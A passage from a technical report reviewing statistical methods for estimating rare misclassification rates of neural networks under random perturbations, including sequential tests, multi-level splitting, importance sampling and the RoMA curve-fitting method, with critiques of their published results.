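The comparison with PROVERO used radius searches, which look for the largest perturbation size at which the test still returns "yes". Each search doubles the radius until the test stops returning "yes", then narrows down the boundary by bisection. On 50 images in each of four settings, PROVERO used 3.6 to 4.2 times as many draws as ProCerDCL. With the confidence sequence, ProCerDCL averaged 83,000 to 130,000 draws per search, and PROVERO averaged 349,000 to 509,000.

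Part of this gap arises because PROVERO must always return a verdict and ProCerDCL need not. Li and colleagues therefore ran a variant that must also return one, under PROVERO's more lenient definition of an error. PROVERO used 2.30 to 2.41 times as many draws as this variant, a ratio that better measures the gain in efficiency. The variant still uses intervals, but all its tests share one stream of draws, whereas PROVERO makes new draws for each test. In the version without forced verdicts, switching off this sharing roughly doubled the number of draws. Halving intervals gave no benefit in any comparison, including simulations with limits as high as 50%.

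ProCerDCL used 61% of its draws on checks that ended without a verdict, because its search is designed to move towards the radius where p is close to θ and the test is least able to decide. Lowering the maximum number of draws per check would save draws there but leave more checks undecided, without affecting the guarantee. In simulations with known failure rates, ProCerDCL gave no wrong verdicts in 10,000 runs outside the range from θ to θ + η and one wrong verdict in 2,000 runs inside it. It achieves this reliability by abstaining, which it did on 88% to 100% of runs near the threshold.

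Tightening some parameters increases the number of draws much more than tightening others. On one CIFAR-10 network, raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9% took 36% more draws, while halving η took 176% more.

A radius search also weakens the certificate. Each check has a 1% chance of error, so a search with 22 to 32 checks guarantees only 78% to 68% confidence overall. Dividing that 1% (α) among the checks restores 99% confidence but takes about one and a half times as many draws. Li and colleagues found that this division changed the radius by less than 1%, so there is little reason to skip it. Even then, a "yes" applies only to the radius tested, not to smaller ones.

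Testing a very low limit takes many queries under any stopping rule. Even a classifier that never fails needs about ln(1/α)/θ queries to pass, which is 46,050 for a limit θ of 0.01% and α = 1%. In the compiler checks at this limit, ProCerDCL took about 129,000 draws on the easiest inputs and averaged 2 million in the hardest setting, where only one of 50 inputs passed.

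## How can failures too rare to appear in a sample be estimated?

Estimating the failure probability p by counting failures gives a larger relative error as failures get rarer. With n queries the relative error is √( (1 − p)/(np) ), so if p is 10^−9, a relative error of 9% takes about 1.2 × 10^11 queries. At 0.003 seconds per query, the speed Baluta and colleagues reported for ImageNet networks, this would take nearly twelve years. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, call the computation "prohibitive" for probabilities this small.

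A shorter test can only set an upper limit on p. After 10,000 noisy airplane images without a failure, p could still be 10^−5, 10^−9 or zero. For a system that classifies a billion noisy images a day, 10^−5 means 10,000 errors a day and 10^−9 means one.

### Approaching failure level by level

Multi-level splitting learns from near misses. Physicists introduced it in the 1950s to study the transmission of particles, and Webb and colleagues adapted it to neural networks. It requires score access, because it ranks the noisy copies by a failure score:

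s(x′) = runner-up score − score of the originally predicted class.

This is the margin with its sign reversed. It is −0.86 for the clean airplane and turns positive when the label changes. A tester who sees only labels cannot compute it, and so can't tell which of the copies that keep their label came closest to failing. Heavily rounded scores cause the same problem, for example when a service returns "airplane 1.00" for thousands of copies.

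The procedure works in rounds:

1. Draw 10,000 noisy copies of the image and compute the failure score of each.
2. Set the first level, L₁, at the value that the top tenth of the copies reach, and discard the other 9,000.
3. Resample by picking 10,000 times at random from the 1,000 survivors, which produces many duplicates.
4. Move each duplicate around at random, without letting its failure score drop below L₁.
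5. Set L₂ at the value that the top tenth of the new copies reach, and continue until at least a tenth of the copies have a failure score of zero or more.

The estimate is the product of the shares that survived each round, because

p = Pr[ s ≥ L₁ ] · Pr[ s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁ ] · … · Pr[ s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_(K−1) ],

where K is the number of levels, the last of which is zero. If p is 10^−9, this takes nine levels with a probability of one tenth each, and 10,000 copies are plenty for estimating a probability of one tenth. If the copies were independent, the relative variance of each share would be 0.9/(0.1 × 10,000), or 0.0009. Over nine levels this adds up to 0.0081, and the square root of that is a relative error of 9%.

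The moves in step 4 follow the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way of sampling from a distribution that is hard to draw from directly. For uniform noise, the algorithm proposes a small random step. If the new image is still in the perturbation set and its failure score is above the level, the copy moves there. Otherwise it stays where it is. A step from A to B is as likely as a step from B to A, so copies spread evenly over the region above the level remain evenly spread. After enough moves, a copy's position depends little on its parent's. Webb and colleagues adjust the length of the steps so that the algorithm accepts about 23% of them.

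If p is zero, the failure score never reaches zero and the procedure would never stop. Webb and colleagues therefore added a cut-off, P_min. The running product can only shrink, so once it falls below P_min, the procedure stops and returns a failure rate of zero.

### What the moves cost, and what they do to the guarantee

Nearly every proposed move requires a query. With 1,000 moves per copy, a setting Webb and colleagues often used, the eight rounds of moves between nine levels take 80 million queries, about 1,500 times fewer than plain sampling would need. Plain sampling needs fewer queries than splitting when failures are more common. At p = 10^−3, it takes about 370,000 queries to reach the precision that splitting reaches with 20 million. The two methods need the same number of queries at a p between 10^−5 and 10^−6.

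The 9% error is also a best case. Cérou and Guyader (2014) prove in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* that setting the levels during the run is as accurate as placing them optimally in advance, provided the number of copies is very large. But their variance formula contains extra terms that vanish only if each moved copy is independent of its parent. In practice, moved copies remain correlated with their parents, which increases the error by an amount that depends on the classifier.

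Splitting has no equivalent of the Clopper–Pearson interval, because that interval requires independent draws and only the first 10,000 copies are independent. Bréhier and colleagues show that the estimate is correct on average if every new copy is an independent draw from above the level. They note that Metropolis–Hastings moves introduce a bias that disappears only as the number of moves goes to infinity.

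A failure that splitting finds is still a genuine adversarial example, however correlated the copies are.

### How splitting compared with formal verification

Webb and colleagues first tested their method on a network small enough to verify formally, which has six inputs and predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could be violated and the other 328 could not. Splitting, with 10,000 copies and 1,000 moves per level, returned an estimate of zero for all 328 and found a violation for all 172. Plain sampling with 10 billion queries per property missed the eight rarest violations. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, and a plain sampling run about 3 minutes. These times overstate splitting's speed advantage when failures are common, because plain sampling used all 10 billion queries even where a few thousand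 would have been enough.

In their next experiments, Webb and colleagues compared splitting with up to 5 billion plain queries on ten MNIST digit images and ten CIFAR-10 photographs, using networks with two hidden layers. They then tested a much larger network, with about 2 million parameters, on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Graphics memory limited them to 300 copies at a time in that test. The two methods agreed wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure them.

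For rarer failures, Webb and colleagues could compare their estimates only with other estimates made with more moves. These converged, but took more moves on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, up to 2,000 per level. They also found that keeping more than a tenth of the copies per round biased the estimates unless they increased the number of moves, although in theory keeping more should reduce the error.

The last experiment followed an MNIST network through 100 rounds of training meant to make it provably robust to changes of up to ε = 0.1. Failure rates on 50 test digits also fell at ε = 0.2, but at ε = 0.3 they started to rise again after about 20 rounds. Wong and Kolter's training method can also produce white-box certificates, so Webb and colleagues could compare splitting with proofs a second time. The certificates give a lower bound on the share of digits that have no adversarial example, and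 splitting gives an upper bound, because it reports a positive failure rate only after finding such an example. Computing the certificates took more graphics memory than was available at ε = 0.2 and 0.3, and also at ε = 0.1 for the first 31 rounds.

In that experiment the cut-off P_min was e^−250, or about 10^−109. Even a share that small can contain many adversarial examples, because the perturbation set is so large. At ε = 0.1, each of the 784 pixels of a digit can take at least 26 of the usual 256 brightness levels, which makes at least 10^1,109 different images. A share of 10^−109 would be about 10^1,000 adversarial examples.

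### A pass-or-fail test with two copies

Deciding whether p is below a limit θ takes far fewer copies than estimating p. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, use a variant of splitting called Last Particle, often with just two copies. At each step the method discards the copy with the lowest failure score, duplicates a survivor and moves the duplicate 20 to 50 times, keeping it above the discarded copy's score. With ideal moves, the number of discards before every copy is a failure follows a Poisson distribution with mean

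N · ln(1/p),

where N is the number of copies. Apart from N, the formula depends only on p, as in the coin-toss argument.

Suppose θ is 10^−10 and the tester uses two copies. If p were equal to θ, both copies would become failures after 46 discards on average, and the chance of needing 64 or more would be below 1%. The classifier therefore passes if the copies have not both become failures after 64 discards. If p is larger than θ, failure tends to come sooner, so a false pass is even less likely. With 50 moves per discard, the test takes about 3,200 queries, while plain sampling would need 46 billion queries without a failure to support the same limit at the same confidence. The number of queries grows with ln(1/θ) instead of 1/θ.

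These savings make the test more likely to reject good classifiers. By the Poisson formula, a classifier with a failure rate of 10^−12, a hundred times better than the limit, would fail this test about 86% of the time. With 20 copies the chance drops to about 4%, but the test then needs 512 discards. Wrongly rejecting a good classifier is safer than accepting a bad one, and a classifier that never fails always passes.

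False passes are the bigger worry, because the 1% error probability holds only for ideal moves. Tit and colleagues prove that the true distribution approaches the ideal one exponentially fast as the number of moves grows, but a tester can't determine from this result whether 50 moves are enough for a particular network.

Experiments by Tit and colleagues suggest that their test can sometimes pass a network that has failures. They used ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. They checked five properties of each network, with a limit of 10^−50, and compared the results with those of ERAN, the white-box verifier. The test passed all 107 cases that ERAN had proved, but also nine of the 112 that ERAN had rejected.

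Tit and colleagues attribute the nine false passes to a limit that was not low enough, which is hard to believe. The networks have five inputs, so a failure region that fills 10^−50 of the input box and is about equally wide in every direction would span only 10^−10 of the box's width, which is finer than the 32-bit arithmetic most networks use. An extremely thin region could be that small, but it seems at least as likely that the copies got stuck at a high failure score somewhere else. That would also fit with ten repetitions giving identical decisions.

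On MNIST, Tit and colleagues set the limit at 10^−35 and compared their test with DeepPoly, a fast method within ERAN that can prove robustness but often fails to do so:

| Largest change per pixel | Proved robust by DeepPoly | Passed by Last Particle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% |
| 0.06 | 28% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% |

The true share of images without adversarial examples lies between the two columns, because DeepPoly's certificates are proofs and Last Particle finds an adversarial example for every image it rejects. At a change of 0.1 per pixel, the share is therefore between 22% and 85%. Last Particle took about a second per image, and DeepPoly took six to nine. Last Particle also works on networks far too large for exact verification. For ResNet50, a 50-layer network for ImageNet photographs, a test with a limit of 10^−15 averaged about 1,500 queries and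 half a minute per image at the smallest perturbation size.

### Too few moves make a classifier look safer

The later paper *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) gives up the black-box setting so that its algorithm can use the gradient of the failure score to propose steps that are more likely to lead towards failure. Because gradients require a smooth target, the algorithm replaces the sharp levels with a penalty on negative failure scores, which it strengthens step by step until only failures remain.

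On an MNIST digit with changes of up to 0.15 per pixel, the new algorithm gave a stable estimate with 10 moves per stage. Webb and colleagues' method needed at least 500, and its estimates were too low with fewer. A black-box tester can't easily copy this improvement because each of the new moves needs a gradient, and approximating one from the scores takes 785 queries for a 784-pixel digit. Ten moves would therefore take at least 7,850 queries, many more than the 500 ordinary moves they replace would need.

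On one ImageNet photograph classified by a ResNet-18, the splitting method of Webb and colleagues gave an estimated failure rate of zero, even with many copies and many moves. The gradient-based algorithm gave a positive estimate. So did its black-box version, which uses random steps, though its estimates varied more. An estimate of zero from splitting can therefore be wrong even when another black-box method can detect failures.

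This also casts doubt on ACE, a shortcut from *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). ACE runs splitting on a few dozen images. For hundreds of others, it fits a normal curve to the margins, which takes much less computation, and calibrates the resulting estimates using the splitting results. On handwritten characters, ACE estimated that about 86% of images had a failure rate of at most 10^−10. With 800 images, 60 of them used for splitting, the standard deviation between runs was 0.9 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for splitting alone, which took slightly more time. But ACE made only ten moves per level. If that was too few, the splitting estimates were too low, and the calibration passed the error on to all the other images.

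### Failures that the score does not lead to

More moves don't help much if a rising failure score leads away from the failures. Suppose blurring the airplane photograph gradually raises the score for bird, but never enough to change the label. Elsewhere in the perturbation set, the network labels a small cluster of images "truck" but confidently labels all the images around it "airplane". Splitting keeps the blurry copies and discards the images near the cluster. Perfect moves would still find the cluster, but small steps can't reach it from the blurry copies.

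If the island makes up 10^−5 of the perturbation set, the first 10,000 copies miss it about nine times out of ten, and the run ends with an estimate of zero. In about one run in ten, a copy lands on the island, and its descendants multiply tenfold per round until they make up a tenth of all copies. The estimate is then about 10^−4, which is ten times too high. The average over many runs is correct, but this doesn't help a tester who runs the method once. Plain sampling with the 80 million queries from the earlier example would have found around 800 failures.

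Rare-event estimates are often lopsided in this way, with many too low and a few far too high. Agreement between repeated runs is therefore weak evidence that an estimate is right. If the island had a share of 10^−7, thirty runs with 10,000 copies each would all miss it with 97% probability. A tester can easily reduce the danger by adding a large plain sample, which doesn't rely on the failure score.

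### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws the noise from a substitute distribution under which failures are common, and then corrects for the substitution with weights. If π is the density of the original perturbation distribution and q that of the substitute, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ π(x′ᵢ)/q(x′ᵢ), summed over the copies x′ᵢ that change the label.

Once the tester has chosen q, the draws are independent and require only the classifier's labels. A good choice of q can greatly reduce the number of queries. For example, suppose the noise is Gaussian, the failure region begins at a flat boundary, and p = 10^−9. If the tester knows the boundary point closest to the image and centres the noise there, about 850 queries give a relative error of 9%.

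A bad choice can be worse than plain sampling, because a few heavily weighted copies can dominate the sum. Suppose the tester makes the Gaussian noise on a CIFAR-10 image 10% stronger. The weights still average 1 in theory, but the small discrepancies in the 3,072 colour values multiply, so a typical copy has a weight of about 10^−13 and the average depends on extremely rare copies with huge weights. A test with 10,000 copies would almost certainly miss those, and the few largest weights it did find would account for most of the total. Webb and colleagues chose splitting because importance sampling scales poorly to many dimensions.

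Importance sampling can also miss a second failure region. Suppose that, in the example with the flat boundary, an equally large region lies on the opposite side of the image. Noise centred on the first region practically never reaches the second, so the tester would report half the true rate with a small apparent error. A single copy landing there would have a weight of around 10^23. Cérou and Guyader warn that importance sampling can fail dramatically in such cases, even compared with plain sampling. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), a study of importance sampling for autonomous vehicles, points out that underestimates of rare failure rates are extremely hard to detect.

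The tester therefore has to find the likely failures before sampling. Tit and Furon (2024) do this in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* by attacking the classifier and concentrating the noise where the attack succeeds. They report accurate estimates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but acknowledge that the method depends on the strength of the attack and cannot handle inputs as large as ImageNet photographs.

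Several newer methods from reliability engineering try to avoid losing separate failure regions. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, borrow a technique from evolutionary optimisation that maintains several groups of candidates at once, and on their test problems it consistently avoided the breakdowns of earlier methods. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines importance sampling with splitting. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) first searches for broad coverage, then refines the substitute distribution while explicitly controlling the variance. All such methods can preserve only regions that at least one query has reached, so a tiny failure region surrounded by confident correct answers remains as hard to find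 as before.

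## Can a curve fitted to confidence scores predict unseen failures?

A curve fitted to 1,000 confidence scores can estimate a failure rate of a few percent quite well, but counting the failures works for that too. When failures are too rare to appear in the sample, the estimate depends on scores beyond the highest one observed still following the curve, which can't be checked from the sample. Fitting a curve is attractive because it takes only one batch of independent draws and some arithmetic, whereas splitting can take millions of queries.

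### How RoMA turns scores into a failure rate

RoMA, the method Levy and Katz published in 2021, needs score access. It works like this:

1. Draw random perturbations of the image, usually 1,000, and submit them.
2. Record the runner-up score of each copy.
3. Use the Anderson–Darling test to check whether the scores could come from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
4. If the scores fail the test, apply the Box–Cox transformation and test again. If they fail a second time, return "Fail".
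5. Otherwise, compute the mean and standard deviation, and read from the normal curve the probability that a runner-up score exceeds a confidence threshold, usually 0.6.

The Anderson–Darling test compares the share of scores below each value with the share that a normal curve would put there. It adds up the squared gaps and gives extra weight to those in the tails. The Box–Cox transformation replaces each score s by

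(s^λ − 1)/λ, or by ln s if λ = 0,

where the software picks the λ that makes the scores look most normal. The transformation keeps the scores in the same order. A score therefore exceeds 0.6 exactly when its transformed value exceeds the transformed threshold, and the tester can read the probability from the transformed curve.

Levy and Katz use the threshold to count only confident mistakes. They argue that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when its confidence is low, so mistakes made with low confidence do less harm. They say a copy is a confident mistake if and only if its runner-up score exceeds the threshold, but this is true only for thresholds of at least 0.5. The scores add up to 1, so a class that scores more than 0.5 must win. With a threshold of 0.4, a copy that scores 0.55 for airplane and 0.42 for bird would count as a failure even though its label is still "airplane".

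Thresholds of 0.5 and above have the opposite problem of missing some label changes. On the third noisy airplane from the start of this report, the classifier scored bird at 0.47 and airplane at 0.41, and RoMA would not count that as a failure. RoMA's failure rate is therefore usually lower than the random failure rate p. A tester who wants p itself could fit the curve to the margins instead.

### Two worked examples

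Levy and Katz illustrate the method with two CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 noisy copies of each. The first image's runner-up scores have a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059, and they pass the normality test without a transformation. The threshold of 0.6 is (0.6 − 0.499)/0.059 = 1.71 standard deviations above the mean, and a normal curve has 95.7% of its area below that point. Levy and Katz report 95.91%, but the difference is harmless.

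About 49% of the area under the same curve lies above 0.5, and the network misclassifies every copy whose runner-up score is above 0.5. So RoMA assigns a robustness of 96% to an image even though the network misclassifies about half of its copies. Readers need to know the threshold to interpret a RoMA score.

The first example doesn't need a curve. Over 400 of the 10,000 copies should score above 0.6, and counting them gives the failure rate with a standard error of 0.20 percentage points. The fitted curve reduces this to 0.14 points if the scores are exactly normal, but doubling the number of queries would do the same without assuming normality.

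The second image needs the transformation, with λ = 0.534. The transformed scores have a mean of −0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.092. The threshold of 0.6 becomes −0.447, which is 3.73 standard deviations above the mean and corresponds to a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000. Levy and Katz report 3.71 standard deviations and a robustness of 99.98%, but 3.71 standard deviations correspond to 99.99%, which means half the failure rate that 99.98% does.

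The curve adds something here because the sample is expected to contain only about one failure. After one failure in 10,000 queries, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the failure rate runs from 0.00025% to 0.056%. The curve gives a much more precise estimate, but almost none of the data come from the range of scores where failures occur.

### What RoMA found on CIFAR-10

Levy and Katz ran RoMA on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using VGG16, a 16-layer network. Only 1,282 images, fewer than 13%, had normally distributed runner-up scores before transformation. With the transformation, RoMA returned a result for 82% of runs in an experiment with varying perturbation sizes, and for 90.48% at ε = 0.04. The experiment at ε = 0.04 made 10 million queries in 37 minutes.

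Average failure rates at ε = 0.04 ranged from 0.61% for trucks to 2.89% for cats. Levy and Katz suggest that certification could set separate limits for separate classes, so that a traffic-sign reader might have to meet a stricter limit for stop signs than for parking signs. The difference between the class averages is far larger than chance would produce with about a thousand images per class. But Levy and Katz are wrong to describe the spread within the two classes as very small, since the standard deviation for cats is 8.77 percentage points, three times the average failure rate. Figures like these would result if one cat image in ten failed on 30% of perturbations and the others never failed, in which case a typical cat image could be as robust as a typical truck image.

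The averages also leave out the images for which RoMA returned "Fail", nearly a tenth of the total at ε = 0.04. These are probably not a random sample. Levy and Katz suspect that the transformation fails when the perturbations are so small that all copies get nearly the same score, or so large that the scores spread almost evenly. The other images have an average failure rate of about 1.6%, but if the missing ones averaged 20%, the overall rate would be 3.4%. Counting the scores above 0.6 would have given an answer for every image from the same 10 million queries.

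### Passing a normality test

Levy and Katz say that the Anderson–Darling test "guarantees the soundness" of the scores because it keeps RoMA from treating a non-normal distribution as normal. No goodness-of-fit test can guarantee that. A pass means that the test found no clear departure from normality in this sample, and the test can easily miss a departure when the departure or the sample is small.

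RoMA's normality test is less strict than its threshold implies. It accepts scores as normal only if the p-value is above 0.15, which should reject 15% of samples that really are normal. But the software chooses the transformation's λ to make the same scores look normal, and the standard tables for the test don't account for that. The completion rate suggests that this matters in practice. 90.48% of runs finished, but a correctly calibrated test would have let only about 87% finish even if every transformed set of scores had been perfectly normal.

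The larger problem is that the curve must extend well beyond the sampled scores. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 10,000 about 3.9. A failure rate of 10^−9 corresponds to a threshold at 6.0 standard deviations. With 1,000 draws, there are usually little or no data between 3.2 and 6.0, so the curve's shape there is an assumption.

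A slight departure from normality can greatly change the probability of a score that far from the mean. Suppose 99% of the scores follow one normal curve, and the remaining 1% follow another with the same centre but twice the width. In a sample of 1,000, the Anderson–Darling test has almost no chance of distinguishing this mixture from a single normal curve. Yet scores fall more than six standard deviations above the mean about once in 86,000 draws, nearly 12,000 times as often as the fitted curve predicts. The test gives extra weight to the tails, but this hardly helps, because one draw five standard deviations above the mean raises the test statistic by less than 0.01, and the test rejects normality only when the statistic exceeds about 0.57.

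An isolated cluster of failures, like the "truck" images in the splitting example, can cause an even larger error. Suppose the cluster makes up 1 in 10,000 of the perturbation set, and the other runner-up scores are normal with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A sample of 1,000 misses the cluster about 90% of the time. When it does, the threshold is eight standard deviations above the mean, and RoMA estimates a failure rate of about 6 × 10^−16, more than a hundred billion times too low. A better normality test wouldn't help, because a sample that misses the cluster looks exactly like a sample from a network without one.

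RoMA also returns a single number without a confidence interval. Even if the scores are exactly normal, 1,000 draws give only approximate values for the mean and standard deviation, and small errors in these cause large relative errors in the estimated tail probability. When the true rate is 10^−9, estimates would typically range from about 2 × 10^−10 to 5 × 10^−9. That would still be impressive for 1,000 queries, but much of the method's apparent power comes from assuming that the scores are normal.

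In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose RoMA for certifying failure rates as low as 10^−9, but they acknowledge that it relies on normality and can miss a narrow failure region.

### One assumption in place of another

A tester would expect roughly normal scores from a network that is close to linear across the whole perturbation set. If the runner-up score were simply the sum of the 3,072 noise values, each multiplied by the same small constant, its distribution would be very close to normal even far from the mean. With uniform noise, the true probability at six standard deviations would differ from the normal curve's by only about 2%. Unequal constants would make little difference as long as no small group of colour values dominated. But networks are not linear in general, and fewer than 13% of images passed the test before transformation, which suggests that VGG16's confidence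 scores were usually not close to normal.

Levy and Katz present it as an advantage over earlier methods that RoMA makes no Lipschitz assumptions, and Levy and colleagues add that modern architectures often violate Lipschitz continuity. However, a network made of the usual layers has a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded set of inputs. The tester's problem is usually that this constant is unknown or too large to be useful.

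The Lipschitz assumption limits how fast a score can change, even around inputs that nobody has tried. If the runner-up score can change by at most 10 per unit of L2 distance, it can't climb from 0.2 to 0.6 over a distance of less than 0.04, so a very narrow spike is impossible. The normality assumption concerns only how often each score occurs. It implies that the frequency of high scores falls off at a particular rate, but nothing about the network enforces this.

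The Lipschitz assumption and the normal-curve assumption also differ in how a tester could check them. Someone with the weights can prove an upper bound on a Lipschitz constant, though the bound may be loose. A black-box tester can check the normal curve at six standard deviations only by drawing billions of perturbed copies of the input, which would be enough to estimate the failure rate directly, without the curve.

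### The comparison with exact answers

In 2025, Levy and colleagues tested RoMA on networks whose failure rates they could compute exactly. They used Exact Count, which Marzari, Corsi and colleagues introduced in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023). Exact Count starts with the set of inputs under consideration and uses a formal verifier to check whether it contains any failures, and then whether it contains any correct answers. If it contains both, the method cuts the set in half and repeats the checks on each half. It stops when every piece is entirely correct or entirely wrong, then adds up the sizes of the wrong pieces. In a small example with two input variables and steps of 0.01, Marzari and colleagues found 8,951 failures among 10,201 possible inputs, or 87.7%.

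The method needs the weights, and the work grows so quickly with the size of the network that only small networks are feasible. Exact Count finished within 24 hours on six of the networks that Levy and colleagues tried:

| True failure rate | RoMA's estimate | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10.60% | 9.64% | −0.96 |
| 20.88% | 20.76% | −0.12 |
| 50.33% | 50.48% | +0.15 |
| 55.44% | 54.44% | −1.00 |
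| 68.20% | 67.94% | −0.26 |
| 95.35% | 95.41% | +0.06 |

RoMA took about eight minutes per network. Exact Count took between three and a half minutes and just over an hour, and was faster than RoMA on two of the six networks.

Levy and colleagues conclude that RoMA is remarkably accurate, and it is for failure rates like these. But every threshold in this comparison lies within about 1.7 standard deviations of the mean, where data are plentiful and many different curves would fit. The mixture described above, with 1% of the scores drawn from a wider curve, shows why accuracy in this range is little evidence of accuracy in the tail. Mistaking the mixture for a single normal curve causes an error of less than 0.2 percentage points at a failure rate of 10.6%, but makes the estimate nearly 12,000 times too low at six standard deviations.

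Error in percentage points is also a poor way to judge estimates of rare failures. If the true rate is one in a million, estimates of zero and one in a billion are both within 0.0001 points of the truth. A program that output "zero" for every robust image would pass a test that allowed errors of one point. Estimates of small probabilities should be judged by their ratio to the truth. By that measure, RoMA's largest error in the table is at the lowest failure rate, where its estimate was 9% too low. A plain count of 10,000 draws would have had a standard error of about 3% there.

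Levy and colleagues also ran RoMA on five ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks for which Exact Count did not finish. RoMA's estimates ranged from 0.8% to 2.8%, closer to the failure rates that safety engineers care about. For one of these networks, RoMA's estimate of 2.79% is consistent with a lower bound of 2.35% from a faster, approximate method by Marzari and colleagues. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) presents a white-box method that allows better checks. It splits the inputs into boxes, discards each box once it has proved that the network is entirely right or entirely wrong there, and keeps a guaranteed range for the failure rate. In an hour, it narrowed the range for ACAS Xu networks to within 0.7%, which is still too coarse to test an estimate of one in a million.

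### RoMA on language models

Levy and colleagues then applied RoMA to two versions of BERT, a 110-million-parameter language model from 2018, trained here to label sentences as positive or negative. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, so the researchers replaced random words with others of similar meaning, producing up to 1,000 variants of each of 1,821 sentences. The scores followed a normal distribution for 81.6% of the sentences with one version and 75.1% with the other, and the estimated robustness was 97.18% and 96.60%, respectively. With only two classes, the runner-up score exceeds 0.5 exactly when the label changes, so the threshold is no longer ambiguous.

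A second experiment simulated typing errors by replacing single characters. Levy and colleagues drew 500 variants of each of 500 sentences, and the Anderson–Darling test rejected normality even after the Box–Cox transformation. By the rules of the 2021 algorithm, RoMA should have returned "Fail", but they computed the scores anyway. A sentence has a limited number of single-character errors (about 2,500 if it is 100 letters long), so they could then try every error in all 1,821 sentences and compare:

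| Version of BERT | RoMA's robustness estimate | Exact robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoint | 94.44% | 94.61% |
| Final checkpoint | 93.94% | 93.84% |

Levy and colleagues cautiously take this as a sign that the results can be informative without normality. That is fair for failure rates of around 5 or 6%, where a typical sample contains many failures. Some of the small remaining difference may reflect which 500 sentences they drew. But the result weakens the soundness argument, because if the estimate is accurate when the normality test fails, its accuracy in this range can't be evidence that the test protects against errors elsewhere.

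### Extrapolation where the failures are rare

To test a fitted curve properly, researchers need rare events whose probabilities they know. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) provides such a test, using three small language models of one, two and four layers. The test concerns how often a model given random text will rank a particular token, a word or part of a word, as the most likely continuation. Wu and Hilton measured these probabilities reliably by running each model on 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight sources, and they selected tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each estimation method could then use about 65,000 inputs, too few to expect even one occurrence of a selected token.

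One method fitted a normal curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score, and read the probability of a gap of zero from the tail. This is close to fitting a curve to a classifier's margin. Wu and Hilton measured the error by a formula that depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

error = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

A perfect estimate has an error of zero. An estimate ten times too high has an error of 1.4, and one ten times too low has an error of 6.7, so the formula punishes false reassurance more heavily. These are the averages over the eight sources of random text:

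| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Splitting the network's internal activity into two parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Better of two importance-sampling methods | 1.37 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The normal curve was barely better than giving the same answer for every token, even though Wu and Hilton had adjusted its formula to fit the known probabilities. A tester with an unknown classifier couldn't make that adjustment. The experiment tests RoMA only indirectly, because it used text instead of noisy images and had no normality test to screen out bad cases. It is still closer to the intended use than the comparison with Exact Count, because its probabilities are in the range where a tester would need a curve.

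The methods in the last two rows need access to the model's internals. The one in the third row also extrapolates. It assumes that two parts of the network's internal activity are independent, and combines every observed value of one with every observed value of the other. Its accuracy stopped improving when Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, because the parts were not independent.

Wu and Hilton nevertheless think extrapolation is promising, and they give a good argument. If a model scrambles its input with a cryptographic hash function, finding an input that produces one particular output is practically impossible, so any method that must find a failure to measure its probability will give an estimate of zero. Treating the output as random gives the correct probability easily. Splitting and importance sampling both have to find failures, whereas a fitted curve does not. But the correct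 answer here depends on knowing how the hash function behaves, and a black-box tester has no such knowledge of the classifier.

A better choice of curve helps considerably. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a few hundred prompts to predict whether a language model would reveal how to make dangerous substances once it received many thousands. They measured how likely each prompt was to produce the harmful answer and transformed these probabilities to a scale without limits. Then they compared two ways of extrapolating. One fitted a normal curve to all the transformed values. The other fitted a straight line to the ten highest, plotting each value against the logarithm of the share of prompts at or above it. The second method follows from extreme value theory, according to which the far tails of many distributions have similar shapes.

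One experiment tested predictions of how often prompts would exceed a danger level that none or almost none of the test prompts had reached. The normal curve was wrong by a factor of about 2,000 on average with 100 test prompts, and by about 11,000 with 1,000. The error probably grew because larger samples left only rarer events to predict. The straight line was wrong by a factor of six or seven. The normal curve also underestimated the highest danger level in a larger set of prompts 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

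A black-box tester could easily adopt this idea by replacing RoMA's last step with a line fitted to the ten highest of 1,000 runner-up scores. If the scores were normal, the line would overestimate the failure rate, which is the safer error, because a normal tail falls off faster and faster while the line keeps the same slope. At six standard deviations, the estimate would be well over a hundred times too high. But the line depends on only ten scores, so it can change a lot from one sample to the next. Jones and colleagues also tested predictions for at most about a thousand times as many prompts as they had sampled, whereas going from 1,000 noisy airplanes to a failure rate of 10^−9 means extrapolating a millionfold. And if none of the 1,000 copies landed in the "truck" cluster, the ten highest scores would be the same as if the cluster didn't exist.

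## What does a low random failure rate say about deliberate attacks?

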